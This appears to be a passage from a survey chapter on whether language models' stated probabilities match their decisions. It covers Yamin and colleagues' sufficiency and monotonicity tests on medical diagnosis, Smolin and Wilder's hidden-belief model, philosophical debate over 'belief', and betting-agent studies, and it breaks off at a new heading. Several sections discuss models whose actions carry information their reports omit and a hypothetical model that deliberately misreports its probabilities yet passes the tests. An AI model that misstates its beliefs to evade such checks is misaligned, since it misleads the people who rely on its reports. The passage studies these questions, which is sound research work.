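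*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, by Khurram Yamin and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, presents tests that don't require knowing the threshold. One practical reason they give for such tests is that a developer would fix the same behavior differently depending on its cause. For example, a medical model that asks too few follow-up questions may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat every question as a burden on the patient.

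Experimenters usually assume that human subjects prefer more money to less, and pay them according to a proper scoring rule. Yamin and colleagues think a comparable assumption about a language model is hard to justify, so they look for conditions that must hold whatever the model's preferences are.

### Agents that nearly maximise utility

The tests still need some account of how beliefs lead to actions. Always taking the action with the highest expected utility is too strict a standard, since a language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Yamin and colleagues allow for this. Let $U_a(p)$ be the expected utility of action $a$ for an agent that gives the disease a probability of $p$. The agent takes each action with some probability $\lambda_a$, and these probabilities maximise

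$$\sum_a \lambda_a U_a(p)-C(\lambda),$$

where $C$ is a strictly convex penalty that can make it best to mix actions. Take an agent with a threshold of 40%, for which treating is better than not treating by $p-0.4$. If $C$ is one tenth of the negative entropy of the agent's choices, the agent treats 27% of the patients to whom it gives a probability of 30%, and 73% of those to whom it gives 50%. Other penalties describe an agent whose tastes vary from moment to moment, or one that pays a price for departing from a default policy, as language models do in much preference training.

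The utility may depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. Without this restriction, the theory would fit any behaviour, because one could say that the agent prefers exactly what it does with each patient. The restriction also defines which part of a decision counts as belief and which as preference. Suppose a model is quicker to diagnose heart disease in hospital inpatients, and inpatients have heart disease more often than its stated probabilities imply. An observer can't tell whether the model holds a higher probability for inpatients or prefers to diagnose them. Yamin and colleagues count as belief whatever part of the decision carries information about the outcome.

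### Sufficiency

For an agent of this kind, the patient's details affect the action only through the agent's belief. Once the belief is fixed, any remaining variation in the action is random and unrelated to whether the patient is ill. So if the stated probability is the agent's belief, also knowing the action should not improve a prediction of the outcome, a property called sufficiency.

Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% probability of being ill, and 60 of them turn out to be ill. The model treats 100 of the 200. If 30 of the treated patients and 30 of the untreated patients are ill, the reports pass, because the treatment decisions add no information about who is ill. If the numbers are 48 and 12, the model's decisions distinguished sick patients from healthy ones better than its reports did. The reports are still perfectly calibrated, since 30% of the patients are ill. But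 predicting 48% for the treated patients and 12% for the untreated ones would give an average squared error of 0.178, about 15% lower than the 0.21 from predicting 30% for everyone.

Poor calibration doesn't cause a failure either, because the test uses the stated probability only as a label. A model that wrote "30%" for every patient to whom it assigned a 60% probability would lose no information. A distorted attitude to risk, like those psychologists have found in people, also doesn't cause a failure as long as the distortion depends only on the model's belief.

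### Monotonicity

If a model's stated probability of disease guides its actions, those actions should change as the probability changes. A model that chooses between treating and not treating, and prefers to treat the sick, should treat more often as the stated probability rises. With three or more actions, an intermediate action can become more common and then less common as the probability rises.

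For each action $a$, let $d_a$ be its utility if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is healthy, and let $q_a(p)$ be the share of cases with a stated probability of $p$ in which the model takes it. Yamin and colleagues prove that the choices of any agent in their class satisfy

$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a\le\sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a\quad\text{whenever }p<p',$$

and that the inequality is strict whenever the shares differ. Suppose a model can say that a patient has the disease, say that they don't, or defer. At 10% it says no in 90% of cases and defers in the rest. At 50% it says no in 20%, defers in 60% and says yes in 20%. At 90% it defers in 10% and says yes in 90%. Deferral rises and falls, but with $d=0$ for no, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for yes, the sums are 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, so the choices are monotone.

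The experimenter doesn't know the values of $d$, so a linear program searches for any values that make the sums rise. This makes the test lenient. If a model said "yes" less often as its stated probability rose, the program could give "no" the highest value of $d$, and the model would pass the test because its answers would be consistent with a preference for misdiagnosing people.

### What it means to pass both tests

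A model that acts at random and reports random numbers satisfies sufficiency, because its actions contain no information at all. The conditions are more demanding together. Yamin and colleagues prove that they hold exactly when some near-rational agent could hold the stated probabilities as its beliefs and produce the same pattern of reports, actions and outcomes. (For this result the penalty $C$ may have straight stretches.)

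One direction follows from the properties just described. The proof of the other constructs an agent that holds each stated probability as its belief and takes each action as often as the model did at that probability. Monotonicity guarantees that some penalty $C$ makes those frequencies the best choice, and sufficiency guarantees that the agent's actions have the same relation to the outcomes as the model's. Therefore, no further test on the same three kinds of data could distinguish the model from such an agent.

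The theorem shows only that such an agent is possible. A model that always reports half the probability it holds would pass both tests whenever its true beliefs would, because halving loses no information and keeps the cases in the same order. If the model treats when the probability it holds is above 70%, an observer sees it start to treat at a stated 35% and concludes that it is an honest agent with a threshold of 35%. The tests therefore don't fully solve the problem of the two thresholds. Comparing the reports with outcomes would show that they are too low, but so would the reports of an honest model that underestimated the probability of disease. Yamin and colleagues accept that their tests can refute the claim that a stated probability is a belief but can't prove it, and a model with a motive to misreport could pass.

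### The experiment

The tests covered four diagnostic tasks. The first was to judge whether a patient had structural heart disease, and it used electrocardiograms and heart scans from Columbia University Medical Center. The second was to judge whether a person had diabetes or prediabetes, and it used an American telephone health survey. The other two, on fever and on crying infants, used probability models built by an expert in pediatrics. The heart and diabetes tasks included only combinations of symptoms and circumstances that at least 100 people shared, so the true frequency of the disease was known fairly well.

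The researchers drew 200 cases for each task and gave each case to the models five times. The models were GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1, and the smaller Llama 4 Scout, for a total of 16 model-task pairs. In one session, the model read a short description of a patient and stated a probability. In another, it read the same description, said whether it could make a decision, and gave the decision it would make if it had to. The researchers classified this second response as yes, no or deferral. They used separate sessions because asking people for their beliefs can change what they do next.

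The decisions had no consequences, and the prompt mentioned no downside to either answer. It also defined "yes" to mean that the patient was *likely* to have the condition. A model could take this as a question about whether the probability exceeds one half. Its "action" would then be closer to a second, coarser report of its probability than to a choice about treatment.

All 16 pairings failed the sufficiency test. The researchers estimated conditional mutual information, which is zero if the action and the outcome are unrelated among cases with the same stated probability, and every 95% confidence interval lay above zero. But the sizes of these estimates are hard to trust because the method compares each case with its nearest neighbours, which may be repetitions of the same case, with the same outcome and usually the same action. The highest estimate was for Llama on the crying infants.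 In an earlier version of the paper, which used a different method, knowing the outcome improved predictions of Llama's actions on that task by only 0.6%, with an interval that included zero.

The size of the discrepancy is better measured by how much the action helps to predict the outcome in new cases. Adding the action to the stated probability reduced the squared error by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other models. Yamin and colleagues describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models. In the example of the 200 patients, a 15% reduction corresponds to 48% of treated patients and 12% of untreated patients being ill, and a reduction of just under 6% corresponds to 41% and 19%. A doctor who saw only the stated 30% would probably want to know which group the patient was in.

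The models did better on monotonicity. Their choices were strictly monotone in nine of the 16 pairings, violated the condition in one, and fell in between in the other six. The earlier version compared the actions two at a time. In the choice between yes and no, only Llama on the diabetes task showed significant reversals, in half of the comparisons. The reversals in the other pairings all involved deferral, and GPT-5 with high effort showed none. So for most of these models, a higher stated probability goes with a greater readiness to diagnose the disease, even though the decisions reveal some information that the stated probability omits.

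### Why a failure need not mean concealment

Yamin and colleagues write that rational agents whose actions predict the outcome better than their reports must "know more than they say". Errors in honest reports can produce this gap without any deliberate concealment. Suppose a model internally assigns a 20% probability of illness to half of its patients and 40% to the other half, treats those above 30%, and writes "30%" for every patient because it rounds badly. The treated patients are ill 40% of the time and the untreated 20%. Using the treatment decision along with the report to predict illness reduces the squared error from 0.21 to 0.20, or by about 5%, nearly as much as in the stronger models.

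To check whether miscalibration could explain the failures, the researchers replaced each stated probability with a recalibrated one and repeated the test. The dependence between action and outcome remained in all 16 pairings, and the estimate went up in 15 of them. This rules out miscalibration as the explanation but not noise, because recalibration gives the same new number to every case with the same stated probability. If the model wrote "30%" for both the 20% patients and the 40% patients, recalibration can't separate them.

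When a model saw the same patient again, its stated probability varied with a standard deviation of about 9 to 11 percentage points on average, but this noise alone is probably too small to explain the results. If reports were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the model's belief varied around each report with a standard deviation of 9 points, and the model treated whenever its belief exceeded a fixed threshold, knowing the action would reduce the squared error by only about 0.8% on average. The reduction would be small because the action adds information only when the report is near the threshold. A second threshold for deferral would double the reduction, and it would be larger still if many reports fell near a threshold. Averaging the five reports for each patient before running the test would remove most of the noise. If the action still added as much information, something else would have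 to be the cause.

An error that the model makes every time it sees a given patient would not cause variation between repetitions. For instance, a model might give one symptom too little weight whenever it states a probability, but not when it makes a diagnosis. Each session also starts afresh. If two equally good doctors examine the same patient separately, the second doctor's decision will usually add information to the first doctor's stated probability, even though both are sincere and act on what they believe. The test assumes that the two sessions are one agent with one belief, and a failure may mean that this assumption is wrong.

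*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) treats the stated probability as a noisy reading of a hidden belief and repeats the sufficiency check on the inferred belief. It finds that the remaining information about the outcome is "typically small for capable models". Wilder co-wrote both papers, so this result is as much a revision of the earlier conclusion as an independent check on it. It fits the view that the stronger models' reports are imperfect measurements rather than false statements.

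The earlier version of Yamin and colleagues' paper tried to rule out another innocent explanation for the inconsistency, that a model's preferences differ from patient to patient. A program predicted the model's action from its stated probability and the patient's details, then again with the outcome added. Adding the outcome significantly improved the predictions in 12 of the 16 pairings, and the researchers concluded that the patient's details couldn't explain all of the inconsistency. But the model isn't given the outcome. Among patients with identical descriptions, the outcome can't be related to the action except by chance, so it wouldn't improve the predictions of a program that had learned exactly how the model responds to each description. More likely, 200 cases were too few for the program to learn this, and the outcome served as a rough summary of details it hadn't learned to use.

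### Telling the model how it will be scored

In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a comic dialogue posted on a statistics blog in January 2026, Jessica Hullman imagines a talk about medical decisions by language models. An audience member asks why the speaker doesn't simply prompt the models with a proper scoring rule. The speaker replies that it isn't clear the models would respond to one, because they don't experience rewards as a person does.

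Yamin and colleagues repeated the request for a probability with an added notice that the answer would be scored by its squared distance from the outcome. In the earlier version, they also tried a notice about absolute error, and an instruction to start from how common the condition is in the general population and update by Bayes' rule. The table gives averages over the four tasks, in percentage points. The first column gives the standard deviation between repetitions of the ordinary prompt, and the others give the typical (root-mean-square) distance between answers to the changed prompt and answers to the ordinary one.

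| | Spread under the ordinary prompt | Squared error | Absolute error | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 11.0 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 8.9 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 20.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.7 | 21.8 | 21.7 | 26.6 |

An honest forecaster has no reason to change a stated probability when told about the squared-error rule, and GPT-5 with high effort barely changed its answers. If both sets of answers are averages over five repetitions, as the earlier version describes, random variation would put them about 5.6 points apart, compared with the 7.0 observed. By the same calculation, random variation would account for 7.0 points for GPT-5 with minimal effort and 5.7 for DeepSeek-R1, so those two models probably did shift somewhat. The comparison does not show whether the answers became more accurate.

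The absolute-error notice is more informative because that rule is improper and favours reports of 0 or 100%. If the original reports were spread evenly between those limits, a model that followed the incentive would typically move them by 29 points. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved theirs by between 6 and 11 points, about as far as they did under squared error. Llama moved its reports much further, but it moved them just as far under squared error, which gives no reason to change them. None of the four models seems to have responded to the incentive, and Llama seems to have changed its reports because the prompt contained an extra paragraph.

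The wording of the notice weakens this conclusion a little. Under both rules, the notice ended with a request for the model's best probability estimate, which conflicts with the incentive under absolute error. A model that could apply the rule correctly might still have followed the explicit request. An experimenter could instead request the answer with the best expected score.

The instruction to use Bayes' rule changed every model's probabilities more than either scoring rule did. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the models' beliefs may be more stable across decision tasks than across changes of "persona". A simpler explanation is that the instruction described a different way of calculating the answer. Either way, the probability depends on how the model approaches the question. People can be inconsistent too. The researchers cite a 2022 experiment in which more than half of the human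 subjects failed a test of whether their probabilities stayed the same when the prize changed.

### Probabilities before and after a further finding

The researchers also tested whether the models' probabilities were consistent with each other. By the law of iterated expectation, the probability of an event must equal the average of its probabilities given each possible result of a further observation, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose a model gives a patient a 60% chance of an abnormal electrocardiogram, a 50% chance of heart disease if it is abnormal, and a 10% chance if it is normal. The overall probability of heart disease should then be $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0.1=0.34$.

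The models' answers usually broke this law by much more than those of a statistical program trained on the true probabilities. No model was consistently better than the others, and the models whose decisions best matched their stated probabilities were not reliably more coherent, so a developer can't use a test of decisions in place of a test of coherence, or the reverse. In the example, a model could state 25% instead of 34% and always diagnose or defer in line with the 25%. Its decisions would then match its stated probability, but that probability would still contradict its answers about the electrocardiogram.

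### Whether "belief" is the right word

In Hullman's dialogue, the speaker barely gets to present any results because the audience objects to the word "beliefs". The speaker suggests "subjective distributions", but someone objects that "subjective" implies a person who experiences something. The audience also rejects "risk representations" because models don't feel anything, and the speaker then tries "pseudo-probability vectors" and finally "states". In the comments, Hullman explains that decision theorists conventionally call any probability distribution elicited for a decision problem a belief distribution, and that nobody minds when they apply the term to an idealised rational agent. She doesn't recommend using it casually for language models, and concludes that it is "messy either way". One reader replies that the technical awkwardness of the other terms matters less than the risk that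 "belief" will lead people to think of a program as a person.

The speaker's best argument is that human beliefs have the same problems. People's reported beliefs depend on how researchers ask about them, often break the laws of probability, and don't always explain their decisions. The speaker therefore proposes looking in models for the properties we hope to find in human beliefs, such as some correspondence with behaviour. Yamin and colleagues do this. Their conditions don't mention experience or consciousness, so someone who dislikes the word "belief" can replace it without changing the results.

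People who hear that a model's "stated beliefs" fail to match its actions are likely to suspect that it is hiding its real beliefs. With the replacement, they would hear that a number from one session leaves out information that affects a decision in another, and they would first want to know how noisy the number is.

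## Sixteen answers explained by one degree of belief

The medical tests compared one stated probability with one decision. But a person's belief that it will rain usually affects many things they say and do, such as the forecast they give and the coat they wear. Smolin and Wilder therefore asked language models sixteen questions about each of many uncertain events and tested whether a single hidden degree of belief about each event could explain the answers. For the most capable models, it explained most of the answers. How strongly this suggests that the models have beliefs depends on how belief is defined.

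### What would count as a belief

According to interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it has them and acts rationally on them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's claim that such a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". This view requires nothing further of the system's internal workings.

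In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who write about a model's confidence usually mean it literally, because they say they want honest models, not ones that merely imitate a well-calibrated person. Confidence in this literal sense must be a mental state that helps to cause behaviour. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have such states but consider the evidence inconclusive. For example, a probe can often detect from a model's activations whether a statement is true, but it could also do so if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth.

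They also doubt that the usual methods would measure a model's confidence if it had any. A stated probability is one random draw from several the model could have given. The frequencies of repeated answers depend on the sampling temperature, so a user can change them without changing the model. Token probabilities apply to words rather than to the claim that a belief is about. Hofweber and colleagues' definition, which takes the affirmative share of all affirmative and negative replies, leaves out replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. Its result can also change when someone rewords the question.

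Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, start from bets and scoring rules, which elicit honest reports from people who want the money. A model can't receive the payment, and it isn't clear that it would care about money if it could. They conclude that these methods don't work on models and propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth. They set four standards for it, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

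- It should be accurate about facts that the model ought to know.
- It should be coherent, so that it roughly obeys the laws of probability and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- It should be uniform, meaning that the same method of reading it works for cities, numbers and people.
- The model should use it, so that altering it changes the output as a change of belief would.

Accuracy alone is not enough. Herrmann and Levinstein tested a probe that identified true statements with over 80% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", even after some training on other negated sentences. Coherence alone is not enough either, because "most Westerners believe this" follows nearly the same logic as "this is true".

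These standards are hard to apply to forecasts because researchers can check accuracy only on settled facts. They would have to validate a probe on capital cities, for example, and then trust it on elections. That requires uniformity, and Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against it. In one study, the direction in a model's activations that separated true from false statements differed even between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

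*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that methods of this kind are too fragile and that researchers should ground them in behaviour. Smolin and Wilder work with behaviour alone and leave open whether interpretationism is the right theory of belief. They want to know whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it will do, partly because accusations of deception depend on it, since a model deceives someone only if it knowingly misleads them.

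### One hidden number per case

Suppose the question is whether a patient has kidney disease. The theory gives each patient one hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease. Every answer the model gives about the patient depends on $z$.

A stated probability is a noisy reading of $z$. On average it equals $z$, and its variance is $z(1-z)/(\phi+1)$, where $\phi$ measures how precise the model's reports are. If $z$ is 30% and $\phi$ is 20, the reports have a standard deviation of ten percentage points.

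A decision is a noisy comparison of $z$ with a threshold $t$. The formula is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds of acting}=\left(\frac{z/(1-z)}{t/(1-t)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

When $z$ equals $t$, the odds are even. The positive exponent $\beta$ determines how sharply the choice switches around the threshold. With a threshold of 20% and $\beta=2$, the model acts on 75% of the patients to whom it gives a hidden probability of 30%, and on 16% of those given 10%. With $\beta=10$, it acts on more than 99% of the 30% group and almost none of the 10% group. Each decision question has its own $t$ and $\beta$, which Smolin and Wilder estimate from the data.

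The theory requires rising curves because, without that restriction, a single number could account for any behaviour. Its first decimal digit could encode the answer to one question, its second digit the answer to another, and so on. The theory also assumes that, once $z$ is fixed, the remaining variation in one answer is unrelated to the variation in the others. This resembles the sufficiency condition in the medical tests, but it applies between the model's own answers.

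To test the theory, the researchers first estimate the thresholds and other settings on one group of cases. For each new case, they infer $z$ from some of the answers and predict the rest. If a model states 25%, agrees to act at a threshold of 20% and refuses at 33%, then $z$ is probably around 25%, and the model should also agree to act at 10%. If a model's answers didn't depend on a common degree of belief, they would be hard to predict this way.

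### Three descriptions of the same decision

Most of the decision questions come in groups of three that require the same action. In the group with a 20% threshold, for example, one version is an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least that high.

Another offers a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. If the probability is $p$, the expected gain is

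$$4p-(1-p)=5p-1,$$

which is positive when $p$ is above 20%.

In the last version, missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy person. By the same calculation as for Alice's umbrella, screening is better when $4p>1-p$, which again means when $p$ is above 20%. In general, the threshold is $1/(r+1)$ for a bet that pays $r$ to 1, or when a miss is $r$ times as bad as a false alarm. Smolin and Wilder used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for $r$, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

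These twelve questions, plus one that asks for a decision without mentioning numbers, give thirteen decisions for each case. The other three ask how likely the event is, one as a number, one as a choice among five ranges, and one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Every question asks the model to reason before it answers.

The study used 500 cases in each of three settings. In the first, models judged from a short profile whether a participant in an American health survey had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a given player was one. In the third, they read what two groups saw in a social-science survey experiment and judged whether the first group's average response was higher. The nine models ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra.

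### How well one number predicts the rest

The researchers predicted the thirteen decisions from the three probability answers, and vice versa. They measured success by concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two values and is also 0.5 for guessing. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained about 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models' answers were much harder to predict.

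To check whether the theory did well only because they had fitted a separate curve to each question, the researchers fitted one curve to two of the three kinds of description, for instance the stated thresholds and the bets, and used it to predict decisions described by the costs of errors. They also fitted the curve on two settings and tested it on the third. For the strongest models, predictions stayed accurate even when both the description and the setting were new. Neither more flexible curves nor a second hidden number for each case improved the main predictions.

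For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, counting only performance above chance. If the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability alone would give more than 0.86. For weak models, the stated probability was a considerably poorer summary of the hidden number behind their answers, and that number was less closely related to what the models did.

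This partly answers Keeling and Street's objection that a stated probability is a random draw. A thermometer that wavers by a degree still measures temperature, and we can check how well by comparing it with other signs of heat. Similarly, we can compare stated probabilities with the model's decisions. The researchers also sampled every answer at a temperature of 1, which Keeling and Street regard as the least arbitrary setting because it is typically used in training. But Keeling and Street mainly demanded evidence of a mental state that causes the answers, and a number fitted to the answers can't provide that.

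The questions may account for some of the success. Twelve of the thirteen decisions give the model a probability threshold or a set of payoffs, and the model reasons in writing before it chooses. A capable model can write "about 25%", compare this with the 20% in the question and agree to act. Its decision is a coarser report of the same estimate, so predicting one from the other mostly shows that the model arrives at similar estimates each time and can do the arithmetic. The plain decision is better evidence because that question doesn't call for a probability. On that question too, stronger models came closer to switching at a single value of $z$, while weaker models' choices rose with $z$ only weakly and noisily.

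The bets have a similar limitation. The model is asked whether it would recommend accepting each bet, and it can answer correctly by working out which bets are favourable, as someone might for a friend, without wanting any points itself. The bets therefore don't answer Herrmann and Levinstein's objection that a model has no stake in a bet's payoff.

### Thresholds that move with the wording

The fitted threshold for each question shows how closely a model follows its instructions. If a model's hidden probability matches its reports and it applies a 20% threshold correctly, it should start to act when $z$ passes 20%, regardless of how the question describes the decision. Of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plot, GPT-5.6 Terra comes closest to the instructed values. The thresholds of Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B are further off and depend on the description. Models often needed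 a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action under another description.

Suppose a model weighs losing a point twice as heavily as gaining one. It accepts the four-to-one bet only if $4p>2(1-p)$, or when $p$ is above a third. If it gives a patient a 25% chance of disease, it will screen the patient when the stated threshold is 20% but refuse the bet. One belief explains both answers because the two decisions have different thresholds. Smolin and Wilder don't say whether such a difference in thresholds is irrational, since risk aversion could justify it.

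They conclude that even weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities. This is a generous reading, because a theory that allows a different threshold for every question can fit many patterns of answers. It does require the order of the cases to stay the same across descriptions. If a model ranked one patient above another when deciding whom to screen, and consistently reversed them when betting, no pair of thresholds would fit. For weaker models, the order stays the same only roughly.

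Instructed thresholds also help detect a distortion that the medical tests would miss, in which a model always reports half the probability it really holds. Told to act above 20%, such a model would act on every patient to whom it really gave more than 20%, which means every patient with a reported probability above 10%. The fitted threshold would then be 10% instead of the instructed 20%. GPT-5.6 Terra's fitted thresholds are close to the instructed ones, which counts against a simple distortion of this kind. It doesn't rule one out, because the model might write the same halved number in its reasoning before each decision and compare that number with the threshold.

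### Whose belief a report is

Each of the sixteen answers in the main experiment came after its own reasoning, so the predictions relied on what separate runs of a model have in common. But the reasoning in a run can also lead to an opinion specific to that run. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per setting, without stating a probability. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability each time, which gave 750 reports per model in each setting.

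Reports on the same case were more alike when the model gave them after the same written reasoning. Differences in that reasoning typically accounted for about half the variation between reports on a case.

Averaging reports reduces noise less when they all continue the same reasoning. Suppose the reports on a case have a standard deviation of ten points (a variance of 100), and half of the variance comes from the reasoning. Averaging five reports that continue the same reasoning leaves a variance of $50+50/5=60$, or a standard deviation of 7.7 points. Averaging five reports from fresh runs leaves $100/5=20$, or 4.5 points. Repeated reports from the same reasoning also don't show the variance that comes from the reasoning, so they make the model's forecasts look more stable than they are.

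In a further experiment, the researchers took 20 pieces of reasoning for each case and asked the model all sixteen questions after each piece. Answers given after one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict answers given after another, but answers given after the same reasoning were generally better predictors, sometimes much better. An interpretationist would therefore attribute some of the belief to the model and some to the particular run.

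Philosophers disagree about which of these, if either, could have beliefs. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities bound to the memory thread of a conversation, and credits them with "quasi-beliefs". He rejects the model itself, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?*, because it is an abstract mathematical function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because computers in different cities may process successive messages in one conversation, and a single processor may handle many conversations at once.

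Beckmann and Butlin prefer either one model's run through a single conversation or something based on its persona, the character it adopts. The persona could considerably change the probabilities a model states. Smolin and Wilder asked all their questions in a neutral style, so the agreement they found between runs might not hold under a different persona.

Jonathan Birch argues that no lasting subject exists in a conversation, because the only links between one step and the next are the transcript and the model's weights, which are too little to sustain a mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also draws on internal values it computed at every earlier word, and that these carry much more information than the words do. The branching experiment can't show who is right, because the researchers restored each run by giving the model its earlier reasoning as text, and from the same text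 the same weights recompute essentially the same internal values. But it does show that a run's opinion is very unlike a person's, because anyone with the model and the transcript can restore the run and question it as many times as they like.

The answer also affects how to use a reported probability. Someone who wants a model's best forecast should average its answers over fresh runs. To check whether the model acted on its stated probability, they should instead ask in the same run where it acted, although the question may influence what it does next.

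### Prediction and possession

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. For example, a spreadsheet might calculate a patient's risk of kidney disease from age, weight and medical history, then compare that risk with a threshold the user types in. One number per patient would perfectly predict all its answers, but few people would say that the spreadsheet believes anything.

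An interpretationist could answer that the spreadsheet's formula already predicts everything the spreadsheet does, so talk of belief adds nothing. Nobody has such a formula for a large language model, and the same way of analysing its answers works for kidney patients and for Werewolf players. This is a good reason to find the word "belief" useful, but it won't persuade Keeling and Street, who distinguish a mental state that produces behaviour from a quantity that an observer derives from that behaviour. The hidden number $z$ is derived from the model's behaviour.

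An experiment based on Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use would bring the two sides closer. Researchers could look for a pattern in the model's activations that rises and falls with $z$, then alter it. If the stated probability, the bets and the screening decisions all shifted by the amounts the theory predicts, that would be evidence that one internal quantity was producing the answers. If only the stated probability shifted, the pattern would have more to do with how the model writes percentages.

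These results provide little evidence about the other standards. A model that was consistently wrong about kidney disease could be just as predictable as one that was right. The sixteen questions also all concern the same event, so they can't show whether forecasts for different events contradict each other, as the stock-return forecasts did.

The sixteen questions also concern single decisions about events with two possible outcomes, for which a coherent belief requires only one number. A belief about which of four ranges a stock's return will fall in requires three. A doctor choosing the next test needs a probability for each possible result and for the disease given that result, and must revise these probabilities as results come in. A model could answer all sixteen questions about a patient consistently and still order tests that make no sense given the 25% it had stated.

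## Agents that bet, abstain or take on tasks

An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as running a search, submitting code or placing a bet, as well as answering questions. If it has a degree of belief that it will succeed at a task, that belief should affect whether it takes the task on. As with the medical decisions, though, a refusal alone reveals little about the belief.

### Three reasons to refuse the same task

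Suppose a task pays 1 for success and costs 3 for failure. With a probability $p$ of success, the expected gain is

$$p-3(1-p)=4p-3,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 75%.

Suppose an agent gains 1 point if it succeeds at a task, loses 3 if it fails, and gets 0 if it refuses. It might refuse because its forecast is low. If it gives itself a 60% chance of success, it expects to lose 0.6 points and is right to decline. At 80% it expects to gain 0.2, but it will still refuse if it is cautious enough. For example, if it weighs losses one and a half times as heavily as gains, it values the task at $0.8-4.5\times0.2=-0.1$ and accepts only when its forecast is above about 82%. An agent that gives itself 90% and cares only about the expected gain of 0.6 might still refuse because it never applied the rule of accepting when the expected gain is positive, or applied it wrongly.

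An experimenter can tell these cases apart by making many offers and asking for a forecast each time. The cautious agent switches from refusing to accepting at about 82%, while an agent that fails to apply the rule has no clear switching point. To find out whether a low forecast is too low, the experimenter has to make the agent attempt the tasks it refused. If it completes 90% of the tasks to which it gave 60%, its forecasts were too low. All of this assumes that the agent acts on the probability it states, which the utility-free tests on medical diagnoses had already given reason to doubt.

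### Bets against stated beliefs

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on Metaculus questions that opened after the models' training data ended. They measured each model's belief both from the probability it stated and from the token probabilities of "T" and "F" when it had to predict whether the event would happen. They then showed the model the market's probability, gave it an imaginary $100, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs.

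As in the simulated Polymarket trading, a consistent agent bets on "yes" if its probability $p$ is above the market price $m$ and on "no" if $p$ is below $m$. An agent that maximizes expected money stakes everything on the underpriced side. An agent that maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth stakes only a fraction $(p-m)/(1-m)$ of that wealth on an underpriced "yes". In a warm-up with a fair coin and a price of 25% for heads, an agent with $100 should therefore stake all of it under the first rule and $33 under the second. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash got both right, and only the small Gemma 2 9B ever chose the wrong side.

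On the real questions, no model's bets matched the direction of its beliefs more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their own beliefs more often than not. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best stake than a bet of zero would have been.

Some of the error in the stakes may be reasonable, because the market price is evidence. A model that states 30% and then sees a price of 60% might move to 45% and bet less. But it should still bet on "no", since any average of its forecast and the price is below the price. Noise could explain some of the wrong-way bets. If reports vary with a standard deviation of ten points, about as much as in the medical tests, and the model's belief is five points above the price, its report will fall below the price 31% of the time. But noise of this kind can't push the rate of wrong-way bets above half.

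The GPT models may have mistakenly bet on the likely winner instead of the underpriced side. A model that gives an event a 70% chance when the price is 85% should bet on "no", even though "yes" is more likely by its own forecast. A model that always backed the likely winner would bet on "yes" under either utility function. This is consistent with Pal and colleagues' finding that the choice of side correlated at around 90% between the two functions. The coin toss couldn't reveal this mistake because neither side of a fair coin is more likely to win.

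Two further experiments involved no prices. In one, models answering trivia questions could call a search tool, which the prompt described as reliable, if they were unsure. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent agent should search or back down more often when its confidence is lower, whatever its threshold for doing so, as in the monotonicity test on medical diagnoses. The rank correlations were mostly positive but moderate, and they were close to zero for two combinations of model and confidence measure in the search experiment. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent models when challenged, although they had done poorly at betting.

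Pal and colleagues conclude that good calibration does not predict consistent action. Their evidence is thin, because with seven models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, and most of theirs were lower. They also report that sampled confidence matched behaviour better than stated confidence, with average consistency scores of 0.61 and 0.36. But the sampled figure comes only from the user challenges and the stated figure only from the bets and searches, so the difference may come more from the tasks than from the measures.

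In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a pilot study with a fictional currency, bets of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time and very small bets much less often. The size of a bet can therefore indicate how likely it is to be right. The pilot compared bets with outcomes rather than with stated probabilities, so it doesn't contradict Pal and colleagues.

### Forecasts of the model's own success

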